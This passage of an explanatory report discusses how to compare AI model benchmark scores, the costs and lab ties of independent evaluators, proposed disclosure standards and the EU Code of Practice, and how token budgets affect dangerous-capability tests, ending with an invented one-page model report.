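The revisions are reasonable, since an index of saturated benchmarks would soon be useless. But they make a score hardly worth quoting without its version and date, which is why Raschka stores the date of every data download. A more fundamental problem is that no mix of benchmarks is the correct one. Artificial Analysis itself warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", and which model ranks as better "overall" depends partly on how Artificial Analysis chose its weights.

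### Cost, access and dependence on labs

Independent testing is expensive, and every new release makes some results obsolete. The 17 runs on the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard cost about $64,000 in total, including $14,180 for Fable 5, which came sixth. ARC Prize's run of Astra with its standard harness cost $26,000. At these prices, evaluators can't repeat every test as often as they should, and many models get a single run per setting.

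Evaluators also depend on labs for access. Outsiders can't freely test restricted models such as Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic's cybersecurity scores for it are hard to check. Safety filters interfere even with tests of generally available models. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, weaker Claude models took over on 23 of 267 attempts, so the score is 85.02% or 79.03% depending on whether their answers count. Evaluators who want to publish on launch day also need early access from the lab.

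Some evaluators have ties to the companies they rank. One of the three leaders of Terminal-Bench-Science works at both Anthropic and Stanford. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind in November 2026, a week before it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon against its competitors. These ties don't prove bias. The Terminal-Bench-Science results don't look biased towards Anthropic, since OpenAI's model comes first and Fable 5.1 does much worse than Anthropic reported. But readers should prefer results that two evaluators with different ties have both found.

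Independent measurement is better than comparing labs' launch tables, but a single independent ranking reflects one organisation's choices. It is most useful for checking whether a lead in a lab's table still appears when someone else runs the test.

### Comparing two models, step by step

The following procedure assumes that a reader has both labs' tables and at least one independent source.

1. Write down the exact models and the date of each source, and check whether either model has a successor. Anthropic's table can't answer a question about GPT-6.2 Astra.
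2. List the benchmarks on which both models have a score. Keep those with the same version, subset, tools and scoring rule, and drop cases like CyScenarioBench.
3. Find out who ran each test. If both labs copied a number from the same leaderboard, count it once.
4. Calculate each lead within one source that tested both models. If there is none, treat the lead as a rough indication only.
5. Compare the harness, the effort level and the treatment of blocked tasks for the two models.
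6. Compare the lead with its margin of error, and also with how far the sources disagree about the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science they disagree by 12.6 points about Fable 5.1, so a 5-point lead over it from mixed sources would mean little.
7. Look up what each score cost. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only a point apart on that leaderboard, and Terminal-Bench notes that Fable 5 used about a quarter fewer tokens, but its run cost more than three times as much.
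8. Sort the remaining results by kind of work, and give the most weight to the kind that matters for the decision.

Sometimes there isn't enough published evidence to rank two models. Nobody may have run both on the same test, the lead may be no larger than the likely error, or the order may depend on which source or version a reader picks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have no overall ranking for the last reason, because three versions of one index put them in three different orders. A reader can still rank them for narrower purposes. Astra is ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science in every source, and Fable 5.1 is ahead by about 8 points on Humanity's Last Exam in both labs' tables.

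Their successors are harder to compare. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 to 62 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis also ranks Fable 5.2 higher on factual knowledge and the hardest physics problems, but ranks GPT-6.2 Astra higher on scientific work at the command line and on building interactive 3D scenes. The 3D lead is 47 Elo points, so human graders would prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's work about 57% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost, but Fable 5.2's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

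Users can choose a model for a particular job without deciding which is better overall. A physicist who can wait for results might reasonably choose Fable 5.2. Because the model is so slow, O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, recommends it for work such as overnight analysis. A company with thousands of routine assignments has good reason to start with OpenAI, whose models make up most of the index's cost frontier.

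A ranking also doesn't show whether either model is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two lead Epoch AI's index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A company in a similar position would learn more from trying both models on a few dozen of its own past assignments than from a three-point lead on an index.

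## What a complete report discloses

Outsiders can't explain the 12.6-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1's two scores on Terminal-Bench-Science because too few of the test settings are public. Several groups have proposed lists of what a lab should publish with its scores. The lists share many items on test conditions but differ on how much a lab should disclose about spending.

### What the proposals ask for

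Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves and updating benchmarks and preparedness frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use". A preparedness framework is a lab's policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them.

McFadyen and colleagues also want labs to report scores over a range of budgets, using the same range for every model compared. They add that a lab should describe and justify how many answers the model could submit, what feedback it received and how the lab split the budget between attempts. Telling a model that its answer is wrong is realistic in programming, where a user can run tests, but much less so for an open-ended question to an expert. Where possible, they would like labs to explain whether a higher score comes from solving new tasks or from solving the old ones more reliably.

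The most detailed list is for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most criteria have a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit. For elicitation, meaning the steps a tester takes to get a model's best performance, the minimum is a list of methods, including prompts, tools and harness. For full credit, a lab must also disclose "resource ceilings", such as the maximum time or number of tokens. Other criteria cover example questions, margins of error, human experts' scores, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

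The paper includes a sample results table for an invented model. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions (a limit of 8,000 tokens and 45 seconds), 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, a higher limit and the best of five answers. The last step changes two things at once, so a reader can't tell how many of the 11.1 extra points came from the higher limit. A lab that copied this example would disclose its budgets without showing how they affect the score.

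Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards to work with any benchmark. They collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers and sorted them by stage, from a test's design to its publication. Their labels specify that the score in "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, in Artificial Analysis' collection. The card also shows which settings are missing, such as the prompt template, the output limit and the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are). Labs don't have to fill in every field, because long forms have rarely been widely adopted.

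*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a manifest for agent tests, a small file that the harness writes automatically after each run. Of these proposals, only this one has a fixed field for the dollar cost.

| Proposal | Tests it covers | What a lab would publish about spending |
|---|---|---|
| Performance curves | All benchmarks and safety tests | Scores at many levels of computing power |
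| Range of budgets | All benchmarks, especially in safety and policy | Scores at matched budgets, and how each budget was divided |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | The maximum time or tokens, for full credit |
| Evaluation Cards | All benchmarks | The output limit and reasoning setting |
| Run manifest | Agent benchmarks | Tokens, tool calls, time and dollars |

A lab could satisfy STREAM by reporting a single score and a single limit, so STREAM would not replace a cost plot. A cost plot that omits the harness and the number of attempts would be just as incomplete.

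### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. The Code's safety chapter is for the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

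Companies that sign this chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. These are the terms that matter most for benchmark results:

| Measure | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" | The lab can't pick only its favourable safety results |
| 7.3 | "how the model was elicited" | The lab must describe its methods for each test |
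| 7.3 | "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" | The AI Office can read some of the model's actual answers |
| 7.6 | "increase in inference compute" | An example of a change that can require an updated report |
| 7.7 | "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws" | The AI Office sees the full report |
| 10.2 | "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results" | The public gets a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

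None of these measures mentions a cost plot, a price or a token limit, but a lab could hardly explain how it elicited a model without stating the token limit. An appendix to the Code supports this reading. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, and lists adapting the computing power used in a test as one way to achieve this.

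The Code covers only tests that bear on large-scale risks. A lab can comply fully and still publish a launch table of coding and office benchmarks without giving costs, margins of error or the harness used. Even for the safety tests, the lab may disclose the budget only in the copy of the report it sends to EU regulators.

### How far practice falls short

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. They chose cards that were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the card separately, and all three then resolved the differences. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

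OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the cards, so each lab could improve a lot just by disclosing what the others do. All three cards failed the criterion on elicitation, which includes the time and token limits.

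Some omissions changed how capable a model appeared. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version that requires the model to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress came from the format. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with Google's own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version.

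All three reviewers also helped write STREAM, and the labs published their cards before the standard existed. The review is fair evidence of what was missing in early 2025, but not of what labs disclose now. The reviewers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed.

Academics have been no better at disclosing costs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions. A single auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers scored above 0 for cost.

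That zero is slightly uncertain. For two of the eight, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked from the abstract and the code repository, and so would have missed any costs reported only in the full paper. A third paper, AgentBench, did report the number of calls to the model. The auditor also scored inconsistently, giving one of the older papers full marks for reporting training compute but giving SWE-bench nothing for the same kind of information. This inconsistency exaggerates the gap between the two groups, but it doesn't change the main finding that readers of these papers usually can't tell what it costs to run the benchmark.

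### Budgets in tests for dangerous capabilities

Omitting the budget from a report matters most when a lab tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If the lab's budget was too small, it may release the model without the safeguards it needs, because a criminal group or a government could spend far more per task. That mistake is more serious than a buyer choosing the wrong model because of a low-budget score.

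In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the short security tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models do security tasks that take a human about 14 hours, up from about 2, with 80% reliability. A lab that stopped at 10 million tokens could truthfully report that its model had failed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that takes at least 30 million, but that result wouldn't show what a user with 30 million tokens could do with the model.

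Labs disclose some of these limits. The Future of Life Institute's review of eight developers' 2025 reports found that some developers disclosed flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results for five attempts in some weapons tests. OpenAI also disclosed the turn limit it blames for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the new version of ExploitBench. Sol scored about twice as high when it ran into fewer limits. If a turn limit can halve a model's score, a low score under that limit is a poor basis for calling the model safe.

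A budget can also become outdated after release. After OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, users could buy five times as many tokens for the same money. Under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, a material change in a model's capabilities through more inference compute is a reason to update the Model Report, but it is unclear whether a price cut counts.

Testing every model at the largest budget anyone could afford would be very expensive. An alternative is to run cheaper tests and project the results to larger budgets. Tommaso Cerruti argues for projection in *Safety evals should project test-time compute*, an article that McFadyen and colleagues cite. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists whether cheap runs can predict expensive ones as an open question.

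A small invented example shows why. A model solves 10% of the tasks in a danger test with 1 million tokens and 20% with 10 million. The lab wants to know whether it would pass a threshold of 35% with more. Three reasonable assumptions about each further tenfold increase give three answers:

| Assumption | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The gain halves each time | 25% | 27.5% |
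| The gain stays at 10 points | 30% | 40% |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor | 36% | 56% |

All three curves fit the two measurements perfectly, but the first never reaches the threshold and the last has passed it by 100 million tokens. The projections are also uncertain because of chance. If the lab ran 100 tasks once each, the second projection of 30% has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%.

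Past models are an unreliable guide to which assumption is right. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A projection based on the older curves would have been too low for the newer models. A turn limit or a poor harness can also flatten a curve that would otherwise keep rising. If a task is scored all or nothing, runs with small budgets may all score zero, leaving no trend to project. Partial credit helps, which is one advantage of scoring The Last Ones by its 32 steps.

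Labs could publish a more reliable number at no extra cost, the share of attempts that failed because they reached the limit. An attempt that ended for another reason would have ended the same way with a higher limit, so

highest possible score with a higher limit = score + share of attempts that failed at the limit

Of McFadyen and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs with feedback on whether each answer was correct, 65.8% succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit alone could therefore not have lifted the score above 79.0%, the sum of the two. On SWE-Bench Pro, 68.7% succeeded and only 0.3% ran out, so the ceiling was 69.0%. These ceilings account only for the token limit. A well-funded user could also build a better harness or start many fresh attempts, and the lab has to test those separately.

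Projections are still useful as warnings. If a plausible one crosses the threshold, the lab should run the expensive test or act as though the model had crossed it. A projection that stays below the threshold is much weaker evidence, so the lab should state the largest budget it tested and limit its conclusion to that budget. Companies can disclose this limit under the EU Code, which already requires them to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

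### Why labs don't disclose more

Labs rarely explain why they leave details out, so most of the reasons people discuss are guesses. Reed and colleagues suggest that elicitation details may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. Those are good reasons to withhold a custom harness that may have taken months to build, or a method for getting around safety filters. But a token limit, the number of attempts and the price of a run reveal very little. OpenAI published the main contents of its extra instructions to Astra on FrontierCode, with no obvious harm to its business.

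For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the lab show them to an independent body, which would then publicly confirm that the work was sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and proposes giving outside auditors secure access to a company's models, records and staff. It sets out four levels of assurance and recommends the first, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline. The top two aren't feasible yet. Auditing would help a regulator or an insurer more than a buyer, who still needs public figures to compare models.

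Labs also have little time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra, and a lab in such a race won't delay a launch to fill in forms. Recording the details automatically removes much of this problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added their manifest to two existing harnesses with about 30 lines of code for each. People still have to judge what a result means for safety, and rushing that judgment is riskier than leaving a field blank.

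The cost of testing five effort levels on 40 benchmarks is a good reason not to do it, but it doesn't justify withholding the cost of a finished run, which the lab already knows. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that authors leave out costs because they make the results look expensive. They have no direct evidence for this, but labs with expensive models have the same incentive.

Finally, many readers want one number. A report can put that number at the top of the page and list the test conditions underneath. Evaluation Cards similarly offer one view for researchers and another for policy readers.

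### A one-page model report

Most of this information fits on one page per benchmark. The example uses OfficeRepair, an invented benchmark in which models correct faulty spreadsheets. In it, a lab releasing Model N compares it with its own older Model P and a competitor's Model C.

> **OfficeRepair 2.1: results for Model N**
>
> At max effort, Model N solves 60% of tasks, 10 points more than Model P (95% interval: 5 to 15). Model N also leads Model C by 4 points, but that could be due to chance (−1 to 9). At low effort, Model C leads Model N by 4 points, which could also be due to chance.

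| Effort level | Model N | Model C | Model P |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 44% at $0.50 | 48% at $0.50 | 40% at $0.50 |
| high | 56% at $2.00 | 54% at $2.00 | 46% at $2.00 |
| max | 60% at $8.00 | 56% at $8.00 | 50% at $4.00 |

```
Score
 60% |                                    N
 58% |
 56% |                    N               C
 54% |                    C
 52% |
 50% |                            P
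 48% |    C
 46% |                    P
 44% |    N
 42% |
 40% |    P
     +----------------------------------------
       $0.50      $1      $2      $4      $8
       Cost per task (logarithmic scale)
```

| Condition | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring | All 200 tasks of version 2.1, unmodified; no partial credit |
| Models | Release versions with normal safety filters, tested November 2–6, 2026 |
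| Harness | The same for all models, version 1.4; no web search; full prompt in the appendix |
| Attempts | Three per task, averaged; no retries and no feedback from the grader |
| Limit | 5 million tokens per attempt |
| Failed at the limit, at max effort | Model N 9%, Model C 3%, Model P 2% |
| Blocked requests | None; no fallback model |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of about 2.6 points for each score and each difference between models |
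| Costs | List prices on November 2, 2026, including cached tokens and failed attempts; token counts in the appendix |
| Selection | One of 14 benchmarks run on Model N; all 14 results are in the appendix |
| Tester | The lab releasing Model N; an outside evaluator has the result for every task |

A buyer with $0.50 to spend per task can see that the new model may not be the best choice. A regulator can work out that a higher token limit alone could not raise Model N's score above 69%. Testing the nine settings took 5,400 attempts, which would cost $16,500 at these prices.
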